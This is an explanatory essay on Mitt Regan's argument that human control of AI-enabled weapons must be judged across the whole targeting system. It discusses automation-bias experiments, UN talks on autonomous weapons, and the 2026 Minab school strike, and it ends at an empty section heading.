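# Mitt Regan on human-machine teaming and moral responsibility in military AI

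## Regan's work and how AI is used to choose targets

Mitt Regan is a law professor at Georgetown University who writes on the law and ethics of military artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, recognize objects in images, recommend targets and steer weapons. Regan thinks much of the diplomatic debate about these uses focuses too narrowly on autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets on their own. He argues that people and machines choose a target together over many steps, and that a fault at an early step can kill civilians even when a person gives the final order. He therefore treats an AI weapon as a sociotechnical system, in which people, institutions and technology work together toward a goal and affect one another, and he looks for control and responsibility across the whole system.

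Regan holds the McDevitt chair in jurisprudence at Georgetown's law school, where he co-directs the Center on National Security. He is also a senior fellow at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership and a research associate at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). His PRIO profile lists him in an expert group that advises the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, on the law and ethics of military AI. His contributor profile at Just Security places that group at the Institute for Defense Analyses and adds that he advises the NATO Innovation Fund on AI ethics. He thus writes partly as an adviser to the institutions whose conduct he assesses. His proposals mostly concern how to build and use military AI responsibly.

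Regan wrote his first main text on the subject, *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), with the University of Iowa philosopher Jovana Davidovic. They ask what a state owes others before any war begins. They accept that a state may invest in such weapons to protect its population, but argue that it must first test them rigorously and review their legality, and that it must avoid frightening rivals into fielding untested weapons of their own. Regan led the section on rivalry between states and Davidovic the one on testing. Davidovic and Regan made the case at greater length in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023), and also wrote a book chapter on it, *Jus Ante Bellum and AI-enabled Weapons*.

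In November 2024 Regan recorded a long interview, *Autonomous Deadly Weapons*, for the legal education site TalksOnLaw. The site's introduction to it and written summary, *Autonomous Weapons*, mostly paraphrase him, so the wording is the publisher's. Regan alone wrote *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), an essay for the Lieber Institute at West Point and the clearest short statement of his position. A full article, *It Takes a System*, followed in November 2026. Its abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), covers the life of a weapon from deliberation before development to review after use. Regan also takes part in PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, which Davidovic and Greg Reichberg lead until 2028. That project likewise covers the entire targeting process.

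Defense writers often use "human-machine teaming" to mean dividing a military task between people and AI or autonomous systems that work together on it. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* uses the phrase for technologies that combine human judgment with computers' data processing. The phrase also appears in a description of the main US targeting software, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Regan mostly writes of human-machine "interaction" and "collaboration". The choice of word has some bearing on responsibility, because a teammate can share blame, but Regan assigns accountability only to people.

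### One strike, step by step

Militaries describe the targeting cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders set objectives; staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and staff assess the result. In practice, the phases overlap and feed back into one another.

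An invented example shows where AI can be used in choosing targets. Rockets hit a port city every night, and a commander sets the objective of destroying the launchers. A drone photographs a valley inland. Object-recognition software labels a long vehicle under a shed roof as a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 0.83, and reports it because staff set the reporting threshold at 0.80. A second program combines the image with radio intercepts and the vehicle's route the night before, then ranks the vehicle fourth on a list of proposed targets. An analyst reads the entry and nominates the vehicle for attack. A third program estimates that six people sleep in the house next door, and that a small guided bomb would probably spare them while a larger one would not.

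The commander reads the file with a legal adviser and approves the small bomb. An aircraft releases it, and the bomb's guidance software compares the camera's view with a stored image and steers toward the match. Another program then compares pictures from before and after the strike and reports the vehicle destroyed.

A person approved this strike, but almost everything that person knew about the target came from software. Suppose the vehicle was a water tanker, which a threshold of 0.85 would have kept off the list. Suppose also that the occupancy program learned from peacetime data, and that relatives fleeing the front have since moved in, so that fifteen people sleep next door. The commander would then have weighed the decision carefully but with wrong information. Regan and Davidovic argue in their 2023 article that even when a human decides last, earlier exchanges between people and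 machines powerfully shape how that human understands the situation. In his 2025 essay, Regan names several of the same weak points, including the confidence threshold, the data behind estimates of a building's occupants, and the gap between training data and conditions at the time of the strike.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the "loop"

The programs that flagged the vehicle, ranked it and estimated the harm are decision support systems, which analyze data but leave the decision to a human. They can describe a situation, forecast what will happen or recommend targets or actions.

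In another case, the commander sends up a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, with instructions to attack any rocket launcher in the valley. Nobody sees the target before the drone dives. This drone is a lethal autonomous weapon, meaning that it identifies and strikes targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, though many use roughly this one. Such a weapon does not have to use AI. Blanchard and Bruun point out that some classifications include landmines.

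If the drone mistakes a tanker for a launcher, it attacks the tanker. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person acts on it. This is a reason to treat the two technologies separately, because the person may catch the mistake. How likely they are to catch it depends on their time, training and other sources of information. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver", and they find that the line between the two kinds of system can blur in use.

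Regan and Davidovic use a broader category that covers both. They define an AI-enabled weapon as one whose targeting process uses AI at any step, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The guided bomb in the first version qualifies because software recognized and ranked its target. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that such wording is practical because "AI-enabled" avoids the hard task of measuring how autonomous a system is. But the category is very mixed, since it includes both a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own and an ordinary bomb whose target came from a machine-made list. The term is more useful for finding risks than for deciding which weapons to ban.

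Military writers also sort weapons by the human's place in a decision "loop":

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person approves the target.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
- With humans *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks with no person able to intervene.

The labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defense system, can fire automatically at incoming missiles once operators switch on that mode. Regan cites it in the TalksOnLaw interview as a kind of autonomy that states have accepted for decades. He also discusses Ukrainian and Russian loitering drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link, so a human can drop out of the loop mid-flight. All three labels concern the end of the process, so the officer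 who approved the strike on the water tanker was in the loop.

### Three legal rules and four kinds of responsibility

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to the strike whatever technology the attacker uses. Three of its principles matter most here:

- Distinction requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.
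- Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.
- Precautions in attack require all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians and civilian property.

In the invented case, the commander relied on software for all three principles, using the recognition score for distinction, the estimate of six sleepers for proportionality, and the comparison of two bombs for precautions. According to the written summary of the interview, Regan holds that AI strains these principles because it cannot assess context or interpret human intent. The occupancy estimate is a small example of this difficulty, since it left out the relatives, whom a neighbor would have known about.

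If the bomb kills the family next door, "who is responsible?" can mean several things. Causal responsibility belongs to everyone whose act or omission contributed to the deaths: the engineer who chose the training data, the officer who set the threshold, the analyst, the commander and the pilot. Moral responsibility belongs only to those who deserve blame, which usually requires that they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the risk. Legal responsibility depends on whether a person or a state breached a rule that bound them. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened to some authority and face the consequences. An army may hold an officer accountable for a unit's error without thinking the officer morally at fault, and a guilty officer may escape accountability because nobody investigates.

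A responsibility gap is a case where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person meets the conditions for blame. In the example, each participant might truthfully say that they did a reasonable job with what they received from the previous step. Regan replies that many people at different points in the system can be accountable.

A US-led political declaration on military AI requires commanders to "exercise appropriate care" when they deploy such systems. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as requiring conscious decisions about a particular system in a particular setting. Those decisions should draw on the commander's training and knowledge of the target, the environment and the law. Under this interpretation, a commander who simply accepts the file has not exercised appropriate care, but the standard does not by itself cover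 the engineer or the officer who set the threshold.

### Where AI already shapes killing

Regan wrote in the 2025 essay that concern about AI in weapons has "focused overwhelmingly" on lethal autonomous weapons, while the most controversial use of AI in current war is decision support. The United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deal only with autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked states for their views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. Regan regretted the split because each discussion could inform the other.

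Regan's description of the debate fits 2025 better than the end of 2026. In June 2026, a separate set of UN exchanges in Geneva took up military AI in general, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was a submission to them. Autonomous weapons are still discussed separately. In September 2026 the expert group on those weapons agreed on elements of a possible instrument, which concern autonomous weapons, according to an update on the TalksOnLaw page that Regan did not write.

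Gaza is Regan's main example. He says Israel's algorithms list people and buildings as potential targets, and humans must decide whether to strike them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, names two of the systems, Gospel and Lavender. Regan reports that, according to some observers, an order to hit as many targets as possible, as fast as possible, left people less able to weigh other information. They may then have come to treat the machine's seemingly scientific answer as sufficient grounds for attack, a form of automation bias. Regan relays this criticism without trying to measure how often it happened. Human Rights Watch, which documented Israel's digital tools in Gaza, notes that only some of them use AI. The pressure Regan describes does not depend on machine learning, since a hurried officer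 can also defer to a simpler program.

Autonomous weapons are already in use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, after AI identified the targets. He writes that such machines also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Regan predicted in 2025 that weapons other than autonomous ones would probably pose the greatest risks from AI over the next several years. His prediction could still be right, since it concerns relative risk, but these deaths weaken any suggestion that dealing with autonomous weapons can be postponed.

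The United States provides the best evidence of how far decision support has spread. Its main system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many streams of military data in one display. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace its growth from a shaky first experiment by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020. By 2022, a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* reported a decision to give the system stable long-term funding, with every US combatant command already using it. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 that September.

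Not all those users choose targets. The Pentagon also runs logistics, supply chain and budget data through Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In the war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In the same article, senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. In testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on that scale. Neither source shows that AI proposed every target, and neither gives an error rate.

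Speed on this scale is relevant to what the interview summary calls Regan's "paradox of precision", the idea that confidence in AI's accuracy can lead to more strikes, and so to greater total harm to civilians, even if each strike is more exact. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Six months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions shaped by AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

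## What counts as human control of an AI-enabled weapon

Diplomats, lawyers and engineers usually discuss this question using the term "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much and what kind of human involvement the use of force requires. *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum, 2020) quotes an early version by the defense analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that an attack is lawful. It also requires design, testing and training that give operators effective control of the weapon. The US government instead uses the term "appropriate" human judgment. Neither term specifies whether a person must approve each strike.

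### Regan's argument

Regan and Davidovic argue in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that earlier steps shape what the last decision-maker sees, as they did for the commander in the port-city example. Having a human at the last step therefore does not guarantee control, because that person may be relying on false information. According to the interview summary, *Autonomous Weapons*, Regan raises this caution in response to states that want to require human control over the final selection and striking of targets. He concludes that control has to be judged across the whole process, calling it "a property of the system as a whole" in the TalksOnLaw interview.

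The premise is widely shared. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a philosophical paper, also holds that adding a human does not make the human effective, particularly when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The conclusion needs more care, because a final human decision may be necessary for control even if it is not sufficient, just as a safe car needs working brakes even though they do not guarantee its safety.

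Regan's example of the Aegis ship-defense system bears on whether human control requires a person to make the final decision to fire. In automatic mode, nobody approves individual shots, since a missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond. People still control a good deal, because engineers define in advance what counts as a threat, the captain decides when to use the mode, and the crew can switch it off. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a 2026 study of systems on both sides of that conflict, similarly treats high automation in missile interception generally as a result of the physics of the threat, not a deficiency of control.

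But Aegis mainly shoots at missiles, often over open water, in defense of a ship. States may accept it for those reasons rather than because of any view about control across a system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that autonomous systems should never select human targets, and a missile interceptor meets that rule however its designers distribute control. Aegis shows that a weapon can be acceptable without a human decision on each shot, but not that good control elsewhere would make the same arrangement acceptable in a city.

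An officer who approves a machine's nominations at a rate of one every fifteen seconds is in the loop for every strike. Fifteen seconds is long enough to see that a file is complete, but too short to work out that the launcher under the shed is a water tanker. The 2026 study calls this "nominal authorisation", meaning that every attack has formal approval but the volume of targets leaves almost no time for review. On Regan's view, the officer may well have less control than the Aegis crew, although the usual labels rank them the other way round. However, the assessment also depends on the earlier steps. If two analysts had spent a day on each file and could remove doubtful targets, the officer's signature might be a reasonable last check.

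### The sociotechnical view

In his 2025 Lieber Institute essay, Regan bases this argument on his view of AI weapons as sociotechnical systems. He adds that the targeting cycle takes place within the software's longer life cycle, which runs from the decision to develop the software until its retirement.

Changing one part of such a system can change others. Suppose that after the tanker strike the army raises its reporting threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The list loses some tankers but also some real launchers. Rockets keep falling, the commander presses for more targets, and analysts begin to nominate vehicles on thin evidence from other sources, which shifts the risk without reducing it. Regan warns that such narrow adjustments can fail or backfire because they neglect the rest of the system. He also mentions changes that nobody decides on, such as when operators come to rely on a tool for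 tasks it wasn't meant to do.

To show where people can exercise control, Regan adopts a scheme from what he calls "one group of scholars". The scheme is the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework of Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, which crosses three levels of control with three phases of a weapon's use. At the technical level, a device compares its output with its goal and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. At the sociotechnical level, people direct and supervise machines and one another. At the governance level, institutions supervise those people. Verdiesen and colleagues adapted the levels from a 2015 model of cyberspace, then filled the nine cells with instruments that the Dutch military already uses:

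| Level | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The UN or NATO issues a mission mandate | Staff follow the targeting process | The government reports to parliament on the mission |
| Sociotechnical | Commanders set rules of engagement and an area of responsibility | A forward air controller controls the release of a weapon | The unit reports each use of a weapon, and the report goes to prosecutors |
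| Technical | Staff set how tightly to control the weapon | A guided missile corrects its course | Staff assess the damage |

For the software that flagged the tanker, engineers would choose training images and a threshold before the operation. During the operation, an analyst would compare the software's label with other intelligence. Afterward, an inquiry could order the army to change the threshold.

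Regan reports the view of Verdiesen and colleagues that effective control requires activity at all three levels in all three phases. He adds that no single form of involvement can guarantee control of the whole. When the group applied the scheme to a fully autonomous weapon, they found two gaps, both in the middle column. Operators set the weapon's goals but cannot control the particular actions it takes to reach them. No independent institution monitors the weapon while it operates, since the military runs the targeting process itself. Verdiesen and colleagues also noticed that feedback between missions is weak. National reviews often fail to influence the next mandate, perhaps because the UN or NATO writes it.

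Taken literally, the scheme counts against saying that humans control the loitering drone that hunts for launchers after losing its radio link, because no person can act at the sociotechnical level during the attack. The case for human control of Aegis is stronger because its crew is present and can stop it. Regan does not draw this distinction from the scheme, although it would make his position much more precise.

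### What the human is for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, writing without Regan, asks why anyone wants a human involved in the first place. Davidovic identifies five purposes and argues that they call for different designs:

- **Safety and precision:** the human belongs wherever evidence shows that a human reduces mistakes, which may or may not be at the last step.
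- **Responsibility and accountability:** an institution needs to know who will answer for a failure. It has some freedom in assigning that role, and even an arbitrary assignment can work if it is clear.
- **Morality and dignity:** on most accounts of dignity, a human must be the final link in the chain that leads to a death.
- **Democratic engagement and consent:** the people whom a system affects need to understand it well enough to challenge or refuse it.
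- **Institutional stability:** the appearance of human control can sustain trust in an institution, even where it makes nobody safer.

These purposes can conflict for a single weapon. A human who slows down a missile defense may make the ship less safe, and the dignity of targets hardly matters there because the targets are missiles. If the same software targeted people, having a human make the final decision might be essential for dignity even if it did not improve accuracy. The officer with fifteen seconds per file could satisfy a demand for a named responsible person, or reassure the public, while catching almost no errors.

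The purpose of human control also determines what people need to know. Davidovic argues that an operator concerned with safety may only need to know when to distrust the system, whereas a person who will bear responsibility needs enough explanation to form a justified belief. Regan similarly argues in his 2025 essay that a software engineer, a commander and a frontline operator each need a different explanation.

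Regan's claim about the whole system works best for safety, because errors can enter or be caught at any step. It works fairly well for responsibility. It is much weaker for dignity, because if dignity requires a human decision to kill, careful work by engineers cannot make up for the absence of a person at the final step.

Davidovic's *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) extends the analysis into a taxonomy. According to PRIO's summary (2025), it separates the purposes of human engagement from its types and its targets, meaning what a policy should govern. Davidovic warns that without these distinctions, policies may remain aspirations that nobody can put into practice. "Keep a human in the loop", for example, doesn't specify a purpose, type or target. A usable rule might say that, to ensure accuracy, a trained analyst must check every label from the recognition software against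 a second source.

### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue for human control on the grounds of dignity. They object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to.

Shany and Shereshevsky use a story from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but chose not to, partly because of the trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon would use force to the full extent the law allows. They value a human's ability to do otherwise for any reason, because it means that neither the attacker nor the person under attack has to regard the outcome as fixed. Their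 case does not rest on compassion alone, since soldiers also act from anger and cruelty.

They therefore define control narrowly. An operator must be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement, either in the loop or on the loop. Decisions about design or deployment do not count, so most of what Regan calls control would not meet their requirement, however well people performed it.

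Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might be justified despite the loss of choice. They also concede that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They exempt decision support from their argument because a soldier who defers to a recommendation has still chosen to defer, and the law already holds soldiers responsible for choices they make under heavy pressure from peers and superiors. They leave open whether decision support is accurate enough to be lawful.

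Regan's argument can be used against their exemption. Orwell could spare the man because he saw the trousers. An officer who sees only coordinates and a confidence score may formally refuse, but has little that could prompt mercy. Whether such human details reach the officer depends on earlier choices about sensors, screens and time. A defender of human discretion therefore has reason to care about the whole system as well.

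Regan does not fully answer their main point. His 2025 essay is about risk, civilian harm and compliance with law, and most of its criticisms would not apply to a perfectly accurate and lawful autonomous weapon. According to the interview summary, human judgment provides context and evaluates intent, but those abilities help a person identify a lawful target, which is different from deciding to spare one.

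### How far control can stretch

Regan's broad idea of control is also open to abuse. A defense ministry could remove the final human decision and then cite its engineers, testers, lawyers and rules of engagement as proof that humans remain in control. If human involvement at any stage counted as control, nearly every weapon would qualify. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites the military scholar Merel Ekelhof's point that people in an operation must trust their superiors and their systems, but that trusting a process is not the same as exercising meaningful control.

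Military practice can loosen the standard further. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) explains in a policy brief that states' ideas of appropriate conduct often rest on unwritten norms, and that military uses of AI can alter those norms. If armies grow used to approving targets in seconds, they may come to regard that as normal control.

A later version of the scheme Regan adopts should worry him. In this version, which Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) describe in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, overseers monitor a weapon's observable behavior and review it afterward. This fills the gap in institutional monitoring, but it treats the sociotechnical cell during deployment, where the operator works, as a black box, partly to avoid assumptions about the operator's technical skill. An overseer could then check the inputs and outputs without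 learning whether the operator had any real chance to intervene.

Regan's texts contain a partial answer. The interview summary says he wants human judgment at every stage, "not just at the final decision point", which suggests keeping the final decision and adding controls at other stages. His essay also insists that no one point can guarantee control, which rules out relying on good design alone. But he accepts Aegis, which implies that militaries may sometimes drop the human decision on each target, and the essay does not say when. A rule could require, for example, that the targets be objects rather than people, that few civilians be nearby and that a crew be able to stop the attack. Without some such minimum, the broad idea of control is better for finding weaknesses in a weapon system than for deciding whether a military may use it.

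### The UN talks and the Pentagon's policy

Diplomats have tried to write such conditions down. In April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Elliot Winter of Newcastle University reports in his JURIST commentary. The chair's text asks states to:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command;
- ensure that people can anticipate and control the effects;
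- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters;
- make timely deactivation possible;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter.

People can meet most of these conditions before launch, so the text is closer to Regan's idea of control than to a rule that someone must approve each target. Winter thinks the text includes too little about intervention. He would keep the weapon under direct human supervision throughout, with an operator able to step in.

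This work covers only autonomous weapons, and in 2025 Regan regretted its separation from the discussions of military AI. He notes that the expert group recognized in its own principles that human-machine interaction can take place at various stages of a weapon's life, yet its talks have stayed focused on human control over the strike. The General Assembly's December 2024 resolution referred to the whole life cycle of military AI, but informal consultations on autonomous weapons did not use the submissions states made under it. Regan doubts that states would agree to widen the expert group's mandate, and suggests using the military AI discussions to connect the two subjects.

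A principled reason to keep them apart is that Shany and Shereshevsky's argument applies only where no human can intervene. A practical one is that the existing talks are moving slowly. A September 2025 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) found that more than a decade of deliberations had brought limited progress, with states divided over definitions, regulation and next steps. Adding every use of AI in targeting would give states more to disagree about. Regan's more modest proposal, to exchange lessons between separate forums, avoids most of this difficulty.

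The UN has continued to discuss lethal autonomous weapons separately from military AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57 on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, according to the update on the TalksOnLaw page. Human Rights Watch notes that the June 2026 exchanges on military AI took place under a different resolution, 80/58. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements as a basis for discussion and left the Review Conference in November to decide whether to open formal negotiations. The conference works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule lets a major military power block a binding agreement. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had called for a treaty by the end of 2026.

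With Davidovic and Gregory Reichberg, Regan also wrote *Maintaining control over lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a policy brief about the expert group's report under the convention. PRIO lists it with the subtitle "Clarifications on the CCW-GGE report".

The United States has generally preferred national policy to a treaty. Its main policy on the subject, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every target. A government can rewrite such a policy without the consent of other states. The TalksOnLaw update reports that the directive is under revision, following a presidential memorandum on national security in June 2026.

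## Automation bias, testing and the commander's judgment

A human check on an AI-enabled weapon prevents harm only if the person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one and has time to do so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough critical judgment, weakens this check. It can lead to what psychologists call an error of commission, in which an officer acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving the strike on the water tanker because software labeled it a rocket launcher. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which an officer fails to act because the software raised no alarm, for example by assuming that a file without a warning is up to date.

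Pressure for speed, which Regan discusses in connection with Gaza, encourages automation bias. The other conditions in his Lieber Institute essay make a wrong recommendation more likely or harder to recognize. A low confidence threshold puts more doubtful targets on the list. When the battlefield no longer resembles the training data, software can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score, and the operator may not realize anything has changed. Operators who cannot see why the software flagged a vehicle don't know what to check. If they knew it had relied mainly on the vehicle's length, they could look for other features that distinguish a launcher from a tanker.

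Some invented numbers show how these conditions combine. Suppose software nominates N targets a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers miss a share *m* of the wrong ones. The army then approves N × *e* × *m* wrong targets a day on average. With an error rate of 5%, the results are:

| Nominations a day | Wrong nominations | Wrong approvals if reviewers miss 20% of errors | Wrong approvals if reviewers miss 60% of errors |
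|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 400 | 20 | 4 | 12 |

With 20 nominations and careful review, the army approves one wrong target every five days. With 400 nominations and hurried review, it approves twelve every day, sixty times as many, although the software is just as accurate. In practice, reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors as volume rises, because they have less time for each file. Four reviewers who each work ten hours can spend two hours on each of 20 files, but only six minutes on each of 400. If staff reached 400 partly by lowering the threshold, and the error rate among nominations rose to 10%, the army would approve 24 wrong targets a day.

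### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to measure how readily people follow military AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to study a partly hidden image. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

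People with the least background in AI changed their answers after about 20% of AI recommendations. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI encourages too much trust in it. But some of the advice was right, so these rates measure reliance on AI more directly than error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers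 count as algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment.

The 45% figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the algorithm, leaving nothing to change. It covers 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 trials with AI advice expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. The difference in automation bias between cadets and civilians is more reliable. Wrong advice contradicts a first answer only when that answer is right, and cadets did better in the practice rounds, so they probably had more chances to be misled.

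Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often (8.5% against 4.6%) when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. Officers who trust advice more because of claims about testing are relying on those claims being true.

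*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI. More detailed information eliminated this gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear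 limitations.

These results seriously challenge the assumption that officers simply defer to AI. But the study compared trust in AI with trust in human analysts, so it doesn't show that officers catch AI's mistakes. If officers approved 80% of analysts' wrong recommendations and 70% of AI's, they would be averse to AI and still miss most of its errors. Explanations could help or do harm, depending on whether they make officers more discerning or just more willing to approve. The abstract reports more thoughtful evaluations, which is encouraging.

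*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group ARI, claims that automation bias and time pressure "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping." The experiments do not support such a general claim. Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, also found that self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. But a short experiment cannot reproduce a day spent working through several hundred files while a superior demands more, and the West Point study could not measure errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. The remaining errors in better software may therefore be harder to catch.

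### The Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In May the head of US Central Command said that the Pentagon's investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). So most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

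Accounts of the basic error have been fairly consistent. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school building had once belonged to the neighboring naval base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled it a military target, and Central Command officers used that data to set the missile's coordinates. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited reporting that an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019. The analyst recorded the changes in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, according to a Chinese summary of US press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

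AI's role is much less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. By September, US media were reporting that investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes. According to reporting relayed by 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, while Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Sources also disagree about Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it helps identify points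 of interest and does not directly create targets.

If staff did expect Maven to flag old data, they may have made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the file was current. CNN's reporting, carried by the broadcaster KEYT, suggests a different failure. Its sources said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those alerts were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform. Commanders who override a machine's warning are not trusting it too much. Both accounts could still be true if they describe different people using different software.

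Minab is strong evidence for Regan's view that a fault at an early step can kill civilians even when people make the final decision. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because militaries made this kind of mistake before AI. In 1999, for example, outdated maps led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up the error.

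### Testing before and after fielding

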